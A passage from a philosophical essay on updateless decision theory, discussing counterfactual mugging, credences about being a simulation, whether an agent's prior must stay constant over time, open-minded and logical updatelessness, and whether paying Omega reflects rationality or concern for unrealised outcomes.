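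The argument also changes the problem, because Nesov's case stipulates that you are sure you are not a simulation. If you are unsure, you don't know that the coin landed tails. You know only that you heard it did, and you would have heard the same after heads. You therefore still give heads a probability of one-half after updating on everything you have learned. Real doubt about your position can justify paying in practice, but it gives you no reason to set aside something you know. If you are more than about 99% sure that you are the real agent, you should refuse.

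Ana's stakes make the argument much harder for her to use. If she is only a figure in Ben's mind in March, deciding to give would persuade him to help her, which is worth ½ × 50 = 25 because her own trees have a one-half chance of freezing. If she is the real Ana in May, she loses 20 by giving. She should therefore give only if her credence in being part of Ben's prediction is above 20/45, or about 44%. Ben judged her character without reproducing her experience of an orchard in May. If he had fully simulated her decision during their evening together, the frequencies would put this credence at two-thirds, since the simulation would always run but the real Ana would make the decision only half the time.

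Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction of her even if nobody simulates her. One possible justification is that whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. The argument would then apply to many more cases, but Ana can reasonably doubt that an impression of her in someone else's mind has experiences like hers.

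### Predictors and twins who don't run simulations

Cooper and colleagues ask how far these results extend if the agent treats anything that depends on her policy as though it involved copies of her. They describe each connection with a dependence function, which maps the probability that the agent does something to the probability that a predictor or twin does it. They then look for beliefs about her position that make the ex ante optimal policy stable for a causal reasoner. These beliefs must not depend on her utilities, so one cannot choose them merely because they make the right act look attractive.

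Some imperfect predictors are easy to model. For example, a predictor who is right 75% of the time can be treated as tossing a coin and, depending on the result, either deciding at random whether to fill the opaque box or simulating the agent and acting on the simulated choice. If the agent's credences match the frequencies, she gives a one-third probability to being the simulation, and the expected value of taking one box is about $333,000 higher than that of taking both.

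Other connections need more elaborate models.

| How the agent models the connection | What the dependence function has to be | Result for a causal reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of simulations | A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients | Every optimal policy is stable |
| A series of better and better approximations | Continuous | Some series of stable policies in the approximate problems converges on the optimal policies |
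| Simulations that reproduce the effects of small changes in policy | Differentiable | Every optimal policy is stable |
| Weights for each connection, without simulations | Differentiable | Every optimal policy is stable |

The weights in the last row reflect how strongly a predictor or twin responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The more strongly something responds, the more credence the agent gives to being that thing.

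These beliefs can be hard to take literally. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear different-coloured shoes. If each twin considers only positions in which she would see shoes of the colour she sees, she is sure which twin she is and, if she reasons causally, defects. To recover the optimal policy, she must give some credence to being the other twin, even though the colour of her shoes rules this out. So she avoids deferring to her earlier self only by ignoring evidence about who she is. If the credences are only a way to calculate the effects of a policy, they don't give her a reason to cooperate that she could recognise from her own point of view.

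### Where beliefs about position are not enough

All these results require the dependence function to be at least continuous, so that a tiny change in the agent's policy never makes the prediction jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that without this condition, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs about position justify the optimal policy. In their example, a demon predicted yesterday whether there was any chance at all that the agent would drink a bottle of wine, and poisoned the wine if there was. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The only optimal policy is never to drink.

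Suppose the agent expects to follow the optimal policy of leaving the wine alone. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking it would bring her 1. If she is the demon's prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent will leave the wine alone. Drinking therefore looks better, so the optimal policy isn't stable. Planning to drink occasionally doesn't help, because the demon would then have poisoned the wine.

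The proof places two restrictions on her beliefs. First, they must be faithful, which means that if an exact copy of her has some chance of existing, she must give some credence to being that copy. She must also think that if she is the copy, choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it. In the wine case, the real agent counts as such a copy, so she cannot be certain that she is only a prediction. Second, she must not give credence to situations that would never arise under the policy she expects to follow. Otherwise she could avoid the wine because she believed the demon had poisoned it, even though he would not have poisoned it for someone who never drinks.

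The example works only if the demon can detect any chance of drinking, however small. Suppose he runs one simulation and poisons the wine only if the simulation drinks. Drinking with probability p is then worth p(1 − p) − 100p² = p − 101p², so the best policy is to drink with probability 1/202, and this policy is stable. If he runs more simulations and poisons the wine when any of them drinks, the best probability gets closer to zero but never reaches it. Complete abstinence is optimal only if the demon responds to the policy itself. So the theorem does not show that causal reasoners fail against every very accurate predictor, or even that every jump in a dependence function causes a failure.

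Another condition is that the agent and her copies randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent who can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, choosing a box at random is worth ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and this policy is stable. If their choices always match, taking a box always loses $1, so she should leave both. But if she expects to leave both, she thinks each box has an even chance of holding the $3, so taking one seems worth $0.50.

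This condition matters for updateless decision theory because all runs of Dai's algorithm on the same input give the same output. It also matters for the driver. If he cannot randomise, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit under that plan, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting has an expected value of 2. If he instead expects always to exit, he must be at the first exit and should continue. Neither plan is stable, so he would need some other reason to keep to the better one.

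### Choosing between stable policies

Even if the optimal policy is stable, an agent may not reach it. Cooper and colleagues describe identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of having decided before, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea, who gains another 2 by defecting, whatever Theodora does.

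If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, each of Theodora's decisions is to cooperate with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can model each decision as three simulations of herself. Theodora does what most of them do with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she has a credence of 6/7 in being a simulation. Three policies are then stable:

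| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Value beforehand, 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The middle policy is stable even though it is the worst one available. In these models, a policy is stable whenever a very small shift towards any act would bring no immediate gain in the policy's value as judged beforehand. This condition can hold at a minimum of that value as well as at a maximum. Dorothea also has no reason to change if she expects to defect, because one cooperating simulation will always be outvoted by the other two.

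Piccione and Rubinstein give a simpler example, in which someone chooses left or right twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. Going right both times is best, but going left both times is also stable because she cannot do better by changing either choice alone. The agent who kept taking $10 under Dai's 2009 rule also could not do better by changing one choice alone.

Allowing stranger beliefs does not solve the problem either. Cooper and colleagues show that, even without the restrictions in the wine case, any theory on which the optimal policy is always stable has a further consequence in some problems: every policy that gives each act some chance is also stable, including policies that differ in value.

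The driver is better off, because his optimal policy is the only stable one. Even so, when he follows it he is indifferent between exiting and continuing. At the exit, he can continue with probability 2/3 consistently with his beliefs, but they give him no reason to prefer that to simply continuing.

Dorothea could settle on 0.88 in advance. If she remembers doing so and thinks her simulations have the same memory, she has evidence about what they will do and can follow the plan without treating it as binding. If she has no such memory, she could compare the stable policies by their value beforehand and expect her simulations to do the same. This gives the prior a smaller role than in updateless choice, because she uses it only to select among policies that never require an act she now judges worse. But causal reasoning doesn't require her to make that comparison, and if she starts out expecting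 everyone to defect, her best response is to defect too.

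## Whether every moment of the agent must share the same prior

The updateless rule lets Ana rank policies in May by her May standards and in June by her June standards, without guaranteeing that the two match. If they differ, she may carry out the first half of one policy and the second half of another. A critic could therefore argue that updateless choice needs a diachronic norm requiring her to keep ranking policies by the same prior.

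### Two moments, two priors

Suppose Ana's gift consists of two loads of fruit, one for May and one for June, each worth 10 to her. Ben doesn't leave until July. In March, he correctly judged what she would do in both months, and he would have helped her only if she was going to deliver both loads. The frost hits his slope. In May, Ana ranks policies by a prior that gives each slope an equal chance of freezing, but in June she uses a prior that gives Ben's slope a 0.9 chance. She knows throughout which slope froze but ignores this in both rankings.

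| What Ana does if Ben's slope freezes | Value by the May prior | Value by the June prior |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers both loads | 65 | 77 |
| Delivers the first load only | 45 | 81 |
| Keeps both loads | 50 | 90 |

By the May prior, delivering both loads is best, so she delivers the first. By the June prior, she should have kept both, but the first load is gone. She can now only finish the gift, which is worth 77, or stop, which is worth 81, so she stops. By both priors, this outcome is worse than keeping both loads. So an agent can be updateless at every moment and still end up with an outcome that is worse, by every prior she acted on, than another she could have had.

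But two people can fail in the same way. Suppose Ana and her sister own the orchard together, care equally about the crop, and handle one delivery each. If the sister in charge of May has the first prior and the sister in charge of June has the second, they get the same result. We would probably advise them to talk to each other, but we wouldn't say either had a duty to adopt the other's prior. A shared prior helps decision-makers carry out a single policy, whether they are different people or one person at different times.

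Ana can also avoid the worst outcome without a shared prior. If she foresees in May that she will stop in June, she will compare 45 with 50 and keep the first load. But she still cannot get the 65 that her May prior assigns to the full gift.

How much this matters depends on why someone accepts the updateless rule. If they accept it because updateless agents are dynamically consistent, their argument needs a stable prior, and a norm requiring one would be diachronic. They might instead accept it because they think Ana's present standards are the right basis for ranking policies. That argument applies in May and again in June, whether or not her standards have changed.

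### Forgetting and changes of mind

Forgetting doesn't change an ur-prior, which contains no evidence to forget. Forgetting only changes which entry of the policy the agent looks up. But Ana's calculations use a richer prior, which includes what she knows about Ben. If by June she has forgotten how well he judges people, she may give him only a 60% chance of having judged her correctly. That is below the 70% needed for giving to be the better policy, so she should keep the fruit.

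Her standards could also change without any loss of memory. She might come to trust an old saying about which slope freezes first, and so move from 0.5 to 0.9.

Ana could guard against both by writing down her prior in March, but in June she would need a reason to use the note. If she thinks she knew more about Ben in March than she does now, she can defer to the note as she would to a well-informed neighbour, which is compatible with Impartiality. If she thinks her present standards are better, only a diachronic norm could require her to follow the note anyway.

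### Possibilities the agent had never considered

A prior can also leave out possibilities the agent hasn't thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes this unawareness from uncertainty, using the example of someone who discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game. The paper asks what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of something that would have changed her choice of policy.

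Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first, but he perfectly predicts her policy and responds in the way that is best for him. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he swerves, so this policy looks best to her. She adopts it, and then sees him dare. It occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are "crazy" and dare no matter what they predict.

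A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility, sticks to her policy and crashes. An open-minded agent works out what prior she now thinks she should have started with, over all the possibilities she is now aware of. She then follows the policy with the highest expected value under this prior, among those she can still carry out. If p is the revised prior probability that the driver is crazy, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when he dares is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if p is above 0.1.

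This is different from updating. If p is only 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, so Alice dares and crashes. A normal driver would have predicted that she would dare and swerved, so she can infer that the driver in front of her is crazy. But she doesn't use that conclusion to rank policies.

Open-minded updatelessness drops the requirement of a constant prior. Alice doesn't defer to the prior she started with, and may use one she has never held. She uses what she now thinks she should have believed at a hypothetical starting point. Her past acts matter only because they limit what she can still do. The rule is therefore compatible with Synchronicity, as long as her principles for setting priors don't depend on her past opinions.

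Macé and colleagues leave those principles open. They are attracted to the idea that an agent has principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities, and that these principles may change as she reflects. One popular alternative, reverse Bayesianism, would add a diachronic requirement that when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between her probabilities for the old, mutually exclusive ones stay the same. Macé and colleagues cite objections from Anna Mahtani and from Steele and Stefánsson, who argue that this cannot hold in general because new awareness can be relevant to comparing the old possibilities. For example, if Ana had never thought about cold air draining downhill, the idea might make her think that the lower slope was more likely to freeze than she had supposed.

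An open-minded agent can be exploited. If Alice's revised p would be above 0.1, a normal driver can dare just to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have made him swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the policy that is best by her revised prior and be immune to such exploitation. They would rather accept the exploitation, because an agent who refuses to revise must follow a policy she now considers worse.

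Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) raises a different problem about an unchanging prior. Omega asks for your money because its coin landed tails, and you pay. A week later it asks again, explaining that it is using the same coin toss. Your prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so if the deal was good last week, it is good this week too. With Nesov's stakes, ten such payments have an expected value of $49,500 under your prior. But they cost you $1,000, and you will never receive the prize, however many times you pay. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, you could expect to come out ahead in the long run. Reusing one toss removes that reason to pay, which makes it clearer that the case for paying rests on the prior alone.

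Macé and colleagues' rule doesn't help with this on its own, because you knew from the start that the coin could land either way. LessWrong's summary page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the project more broadly, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. One of the original authors, commenting on Demski's post, says that an agent may revise its prior because it has become aware of something new or has reflected on how to set priors. Neither seems to apply to the coin. An agent that stopped paying Omega merely because the coin had landed tails would be updating in the ordinary way. To stop for another reason, it would need a principle for deciding which changes to its prior are legitimate.

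### When the coin is a digit of pi

Omega could replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Suppose even counts as tails and odd as heads, and Omega tells you that the digit is even. If you thought beforehand that even and odd were equally likely, paying has the same value under your prior as it does in Nesov's case. An agent that pays for this reason is logically updateless, meaning that its prior also excludes some of what it has learned by calculation.

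The agent can consistently describe a world in which the coin landed heads by setting aside a single fact, how the coin actually landed. No consistent world has a different digit of pi, because the definition of pi settles every digit. Anyone who sets aside the digit but keeps the definition and reasons perfectly will derive the digit again.

This is a problem for a defence that appeals to present evidential standards. Probabilities that satisfy the usual axioms give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. If the ur-prior satisfies them, it gives "even" a probability of 1, and paying has an expected value of −$100 under the ur-prior. An ideal updateless agent with this ur-prior would pay Omega when the outcome depends on a coin toss but refuse when it depends on a digit of pi. To recommend paying in both cases, a defender has to rank policies by the prior of a less than ideal reasoner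 and specify how much mathematics that reasoner has worked out.

Any choice of how long the agent may calculate before its prior is fixed seems arbitrary. An agent that may calculate for a second will know some digits of pi, and one that may calculate for a day will know more. The first digit after the decimal point is 1, and hardly anyone would pay Omega to benefit a world in which it was even. In the discussion of his post, Demski remarks that the case is compelling if the digit is very far along but becomes less so as the digit gets closer to the beginning. This is what we would expect if people's willingness to pay depends on whether they can imagine not knowing the answer. But this fact about people doesn't determine which prior an agent ought to use.

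One could stipulate that the agent use the prior it actually had before it did the calculation. Most of us have such a prior for the trillionth digit, since we still don't know it. But an agent that had the digit in its memory from the first moment was never ignorant of it, and DiGiovanni's doubts about missing earlier selves also apply here. So logical updatelessness is harder to defend on purely synchronic grounds than updatelessness about the coin, because the defence needs either an earlier state of ignorance or a principled account of how ignorant to pretend to be.

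A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a 2023 draft report by Martín Soto that discusses whether logical updatelessness is metaphysically possible. A commenter on Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* avoids this difficulty by suggesting that agents should update on their calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still does well in the Newcomb-like problems that are likely to occur. It does badly when Omega uses digits of pi, but this commenter expects such cases to be rare.

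Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between what one learns by reasoning and what one learns by observation, citing W. V. Quine's attack on that distinction. He also worries that other agents may not follow the same restriction, and may gain by being updateless about logic when their opponents are not. The participant answered that one can define an agent that has a fixed prior over possible universes and updates on whatever it calculates internally. That seems right, and roughly follows from using a coherent ur-prior. Soto's worry about other agents concerns whether the restriction would help an agent compete, which is separate from whether an agent has reason to count impossible branches.

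### Who has to share the prior

Soto mainly asks whether highly capable AI systems would avoid conflict with each other by being updateless. He doubts it, because an agent faces a trade-off whenever it could let a later act depend on new information. Using the information can help it respond well to its circumstances, but others may exploit the way it responds. An agent that ignores the information is harder to exploit but may act on a mistaken prior. In Chicken, a driver with a vague early opinion that others tend to swerve may commit to not swerving before she thinks any further, and if both drivers do this, they crash.

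Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. In his view, an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted in that situation, so information can't harm it by disrupting coordination with its counterfactual selves, the versions of it that would have existed had things gone differently. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn and that describing them as scared to do so was a caricature. But he argued that an agent's prior determines which information it lets affect which acts, and that no rule settles this independently of the prior. Updateless agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash.

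The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky is discussing versions of one agent and Soto is discussing separate agents. The heads and tails versions of you can coordinate because both can reconstruct the same prior. But if Ana's prior changes between May and June, her May and June selves are in the same position as Soto's separate agents, and being the same person doesn't help them coordinate. Yudkowsky's appeal to what one's past self would have wanted assumes either that the agent still accepts that self's prior or that it should follow that prior anyway.

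Dai himself later wrote that he was not sure whether updateless decision theory was even on the right track, and listed several problems he knew no definitive solution to. People cannot inspect their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about correlations between their decisions and those of others. It is also unclear how to define what would follow if a calculation had a different result, the difficulty Schwarz raised for functional decision theory.

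Another problem on Dai's list concerns indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now". If Ana in May cares only about the fruit she eats in May, and Ana in June cares only about the fruit she eats in June, they can have the same prior and still rank policies differently. Dai's formula avoids this by assuming that an agent assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without favoring whoever is choosing. But people seem to have indexical values, so a norm that kept Ana's prior constant would not be enough to make her moments carry out a single policy unless they also wanted the same things.

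### Uniqueness without a cross-time norm

In the comments on his essay, Soto calls a decision theory dynamically stable if an agent who follows it acts as she would if she could commit herself to a policy. Another commenter replied that this seemed question-begging, and asked whether instability in this sense is a defect. Anyone who claims that a rational agent's prior must stay the same therefore needs an argument for stability that doesn't already assume that commitment is valuable.

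Hedden's view that evidence uniquely determines rational belief would explain why every moment of an agent must share the same ur-prior. If there is a single rational ur-prior, Ana's two priors can't both be rational unless they reflect different evidence. Her May and June selves would share an ur-prior for the same reason that two good mathematicians give the same answer to a sum. She would share it with Ben too, so the explanation is compatible with Impartiality.

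In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) argues that uniqueness is highly controversial and would not guarantee stable beliefs even if it were true. If a person's evidence consists of what she believes or knows, wild changes in her beliefs will change her evidence too. If it consists only of her present experiences, it will not be enough to support most of what she believes. Hedden would need an account on which evidence can justify her beliefs but doesn't change with them.

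This is a serious objection to Hedden's explanation of why beliefs should be stable, but a weaker one to an updateless agent's ranking. If there is a single ur-prior, it stays the same however much her evidence fluctuates, and only the entry she looks up changes. The objection matters more if she uses a richer prior that includes what she knows about Ben and the slopes, since that prior can fluctuate with her evidence.

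If several priors are permissible, uniqueness can't guarantee that Ana has the same prior in May and June. She could be fully rational in both months and still deliver one load of fruit for nothing. Only in this case would a norm against switching between permissible priors rule out something that synchronic norms allow.

### Norms for keeping and revising beliefs

Some philosophers accept diachronic norms for reasons unrelated to updateless choice. Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, argues that without them we can't explain what is wrong with discarding evidence. In one example, a man with firm views on whether capital punishment deters crime reads a study that counts against them. He then involuntarily loses every trace of the study and is as confident as he was before reading it. He may be coherent at each moment. In another example, all of someone's beliefs change at random every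 minute, so that she says she is from Orlando, then from Paris, then from Guelph. Carr thinks she falls short of an epistemic ideal even if she violates no synchronic norm.

Carr explores the principle that people should change their beliefs only by updating on new evidence. She treats forgetting as a failure to meet an ideal, much like failing to believe all the consequences of one's beliefs, and she doesn't think it matters much whether we call it irrational. She also considers a more liberal norm, on which an ideal agent changes her credences only to make them more accurate in expectation. Suppose you know that a coin landed heads, but not whether it was fair or biased towards heads. A colleague knows which kind of coin it is but not how it landed, and you could swap your opinions for theirs. On one standard measure, the swap would reduce your expected inaccuracy from 0.48 to 0.275. The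 liberal norm permits it, although you would no longer know that the coin landed heads.

Ana's shift from 0.5 to 0.9 would violate both norms if she had no new evidence and no reason to expect greater accuracy. To that extent, the norms support a stable prior, but they don't support using it to rank acts after the frost. Carr's first principle requires Ana to update on which slope froze, and ignoring that news when forming her beliefs would match one of Carr's examples of irrationality.

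Podgorski defends diachronic norms of another kind, which apply to processes such as reasoning. He compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. The arrow isn't moving at any single instant, but it doesn't follow that it never moves. Likewise, even if Ana's mental state at each moment determines what she should believe at that moment, there may be norms for how she should reason over an interval. Podgorski adds that if a norm applied only to changes of belief, a lucky series of lightning strikes to the head could satisfy it as well as good reasoning could.

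A norm for reasoning well could apply to updateless choice, because comparing policies and looking up an act takes time. If Ana evaluated one policy by a prior of 0.5 and the next by a prior of 0.9, she couldn't tell which was better. But she could avoid this mistake by keeping one prior throughout each deliberation, even if she used a different prior in June than in May. The norm doesn't obviously require her to use the same prior in both months.

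Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, goes furthest, arguing that people should sometimes keep a belief that their present evidence no longer supports. In one of his cases, someone tosses a coin that has a 99% chance of landing heads. On heads, a machine turns your friend Pedro into 99 copies and leaves you as you are. On tails, it turns you into 99 copies and leaves Pedro as he is. Everyone then wakes up alone in one of 100 identical rooms. You can tell that you are not Pedro or a copy of him, which would be true in only one room after heads but in 99 after tails. Going by your present evidence, the probability of heads is

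(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = ½.

Schwarz thinks you should remain 99% confident of heads, because you were that confident before you fell asleep and nothing has happened since that you would have regarded as relevant. Dropping to one-half would make your beliefs less accurate in expectation. Some object that people may not remember their earlier credences. He replies that conditionalization governs how one belief state should develop into the next and doesn't require the later self to look up her old credences and revise them. In a blog post on the paper, *Dynamic rationality*, he observes that if only present sensory input counted as evidence, people would have to suspend most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes.

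Schwarz's principle lets an old probability guide you in a new situation only if you regarded what you have since learned as irrelevant to it. This makes it different from a defense of updateless choice. Ana has learned which slope froze, and she had previously thought that no news could be more relevant to whether Ben's slope would freeze. The principle therefore gives her no reason to keep a probability of one-half.

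One of Schwarz's arguments even assumes that people should act on their updated beliefs. He describes someone who creates a duplicate of himself, becomes unsure whether he is the duplicate, and so loses money on a pair of bets. Schwarz argues that the person's beliefs are at fault, because each bet maximised expected utility by the beliefs he had when he made it. If it were rational to rank bets by an earlier prior, the loss would not show that anything was wrong with the beliefs. Ana could therefore accept a diachronic norm for belief, remain certain in June of what she learned in May, and still have no reason to deliver the second load.

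## A requirement of reason or a concern for unrealised outcomes

Ana would have a reason to deliver the second load if she cared in June about how she would have fared had her own trees frozen. She could care about that other branch without doubting that it was Ben's slope that froze, much as people care about what happens to strangers they will never meet. On this reading, someone who pays Omega after tails differs from someone who refuses in what she cares about, rather than in obeying a rule that the other breaks.

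Let L be the weight she gives to a dollar in the heads branch, relative to a dollar in the branch she is in. After tails, paying is worth

L × $10,000 − $100

to her, so she should pay if L is above 0.01. With a smaller prize she has to care more. In a comment from 2014, Dai proposed a version in which the prize is $101.

| Case | Cost in the actual branch | Gain in the other branch | Weight needed |
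|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's counterfactual mugging | $100 | $10,000 | L above 0.01 |
| Ana's gift | 20 | 50 | L above 0.4 |
| Dai's version | $100 | $101 | L above about 0.99 |

If the prior probability of heads is h, an updateless agent gives the heads branch weight h and the tails branch weight 1 − h, so its L is h/(1 − h), which is 1 for a fair coin. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that the heads and tails universes have equal weight by assumption, so agreeing to pay wins more overall.

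The preference reading makes paying easy to justify. The agent updates, is certain that the coin landed tails, and picks the act that best serves what she now wants. This requires no plan, earlier self or diachronic norm, and even the agent switched on after the toss could have the concern from its first moment. But if this concern is why people should pay, an agent whose L is zero makes no mistake by refusing. Nesov also stipulated that you do not care, for its own sake, about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. So the preference reading changes his case, as doubts about being a simulation did, and it implies that the person he described should keep the $100.

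### Probabilities as a record of concern

This reading has a basis in Dai's original proposal. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai says that if what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each can represent its preferences. The probability of one-half assigned to the heads program can then measure how much the agent cares about that program, and need not be an opinion about whether the coin landed heads.

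Dai suggested taking as the default Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. If that is true, the heads branch is a real place, and caring about it is unusual only because it is so remote. He also allowed that an agent might have preferences about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically.

A refuser's choice can be redescribed in the same way. Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, let u(w, f) be its utility under policy f, and let m(w) be 1 if the agent makes her present observation in w and 0 if she does not. An agent who never updates, but cares only about worlds where she makes this observation, maximises

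Σ P(w) × m(w) × u(w, f).

An agent who updates divides this sum by Σ P(w) × m(w). This does not change the ranking if her policy does not affect which worlds contain the observation. So one can describe someone who keeps her $100 either as an updater or as an updateless agent who does not care about branches she is not in.

The LessWrong contributor who came to favour paying in the blue-sky case thinks this indifference is strange. Suppose Omega wakes you in 2100 and gives you a button that would hurt you and do nothing else. You would have received the button only if humanity had flourished and Omega had predicted that you would press it, or if humanity had died out and Omega had predicted that you would not. Say that flourishing and extinction were equally likely, Omega is right 99% of the time, humanity's survival is worth 1,000 to you, and avoiding the pain is worth 1.

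| How you evaluate the policies | Pressing | Not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| By the prior, counting every world | 499.5 | 500 |
| By the prior, counting only worlds where you hold the button | 494.5 | 5 |
| By probabilities conditional on holding the button and on your policy | 989 | 10 |

Pressing cannot save anybody. The indifferent agent presses because this makes it likely that she holds a button in the good world, and she gives no weight to a good world in which she holds none. Her ranking can also depend on an arbitrary zero point. If Omega creates an agent only when it predicts that she will press, she presses when the resulting world has utility above zero, so adding a constant to all her utilities could reverse her choice.

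An agent can update and still treat humanity's fate as independent of her decision, in which case pressing leaves her worse off by 1 whatever that fate was. The contributor's conclusion that trying to update is hopeless in general therefore goes too far. But the example does suggest that a refuser does better to say that she knows heads did not occur than to say that she cares only about her own branch.

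Choices in a single game can't settle which description is right. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, point out that when beliefs and utilities are both subjective, a high value for some state may come from thinking it likely or from prizing it. They separate the two by asking the decision maker to compare policies across different states of nature, such as cities with different populations. A similar test for Omega would be to change the coin. If heads had a chance of only 1 in 1,000, the policy of paying would be worth

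0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90

by the prior, and an updateless agent would refuse. Someone with a constant L of one-half would still pay, because 5,000 is more than 100. To act like an updateless agent in every such game, she has to care about the unrealised branch in exact proportion to the odds it once had.

### Values that depend on which person one is

Someone who wants the $100 for the person she turns out to be has indexical values, which Dai's formula assumes an agent lacks. The formula lets an agent favour one copy of itself over another, but that ranking has to stay fixed whatever the agent later observes about which copy it is. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, calls indexical values reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent with them can have reason to get rid of them.

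An example from the discussion of Dai's earlier post *Where do selfish values come from?* shows why. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. He has an equal chance of being either copy, so he expects 1 unit if the chooser is generous and 0.5 if it is not, and he hopes it will be generous. But if the chooser is also an egoist, it will take the single unit for itself. He would therefore want to turn himself into a different kind of agent before the copying.

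The same post lists three ways to design a selfish agent. The first has a utility function that depends only on what the agent perceives. The second has a fixed utility function over the world that includes a detailed description of the agent, so it favours that individual wherever he is. Dai doubts that people are born like this, since nobody has such a description in the brain at birth. The third starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. Dai says agents of the first and third designs refuse to pay Omega.

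In the third design, L drops from 1 to 0 when the agent hears "tails". Ana might be like this. Her evidence changed between March and May, but learning which slope froze may also have made her stop caring about the Ana whose trees were ruined. If so, her values changed too, and she is more like Ulysses than she first appeared. We couldn't tell from what she does with the fruit whether her values had changed.

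Dai thinks full updatelessness is problematic for beings with selfish values, so he considered positions between updating and full updatelessness. An agent might care about the other branch, or only about herself in it, but less than she cares about this one. Or the part of her utility function that concerns other people might stay the same whatever she observes, while the part that concerns herself changes with her observations. She could then pay Omega if the prize for heads had been a cure for a stranger, but refuse if it had been cash for herself.

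Partial concern probably describes many people's reactions to these cases fairly well, but it doesn't make an agent dynamically consistent. Suppose L is one-half after tails and the prize is $150. Before the toss, when she weighs the branches equally, agreeing to pay is worth $25. After tails, paying costs $100 and secures something worth only $75 to her, so she refuses, even though she would have paid up to $25 beforehand to bind herself.

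### Risks already borne and outcomes that never occurred

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that a branch that did not occur may affect a present choice, for people whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses, and one child wins. If only future outcomes counted, she should want to toss again, as the losing child urges her to, because she faces the same choice as before. Machina thinks she can reasonably give the winner the treat, because the loser has had a chance.

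A payer could say something similar to Omega. Because she is someone who pays, she had an even chance of $10,000, and the $100 is what that chance cost. This reply fits a person who slept through the toss better than the agent an engineer switched on afterwards, which was never exposed to any risk. And the mother's reason is about the branch she is in, where one child has had a fair chance and the other has won. She is not trying to get anything for the child who would have won if the coin had landed the other way. Machina's argument allows people to give weight to past risks, but does not require this of anyone whose preferences fit expected utility theory.

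Koch and colleagues go further in letting utility depend on what did not happen. A doctor choosing between a standard drug and an experimental one might think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived on the standard drug than to fail to save one who would have died on it. Her utility then depends on two outcomes, of which only one ever occurs. Critics had claimed that such utilities are incoherent, citing a choice between two games of Russian roulette. In one you survive with probability 5/6, and in the other with probability 6/7. Suppose that your fates in the two games are independent. Being saved by choosing the first game, when the second would have killed you, counts for 1. Being saved by choosing the second, when the first would have killed you, counts for only ½. Then

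- first game: 5/6 × 1/7 × 1 = 5/42
- second game: 6/7 × 1/6 × ½ = 3/42,

and you ought to choose the deadlier one.

Koch and colleagues respond by applying the same numbers to a judge who must either release an arrestee or impose cash bail, where "survival" means not being rearrested before trial. Bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge may still prefer release because she gives more weight to harm the state causes than to harm it prevents, and that preference isn't absurd. They also prove that this kind of expected utility satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard coherence conditions for preferences between gambles, as long as the preferences range over complete sets of potential outcomes. The same preferences can violate the axioms when one looks only at the outcomes that occur.

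Their unrealised outcomes belong to decisions that nobody took, while the agent who pays Omega cares about what her policy would have brought her had a coin landed differently. The formal point still applies. If her preferences are over pairs of what happens on tails and what would have happened on heads, then (utility on tails) + L × (utility on heads) is an ordinary utility function. The axioms hold whether or not L is zero, so they allow her to care about the heads branch but don't require it.

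### A concern or a redescription of the verdict

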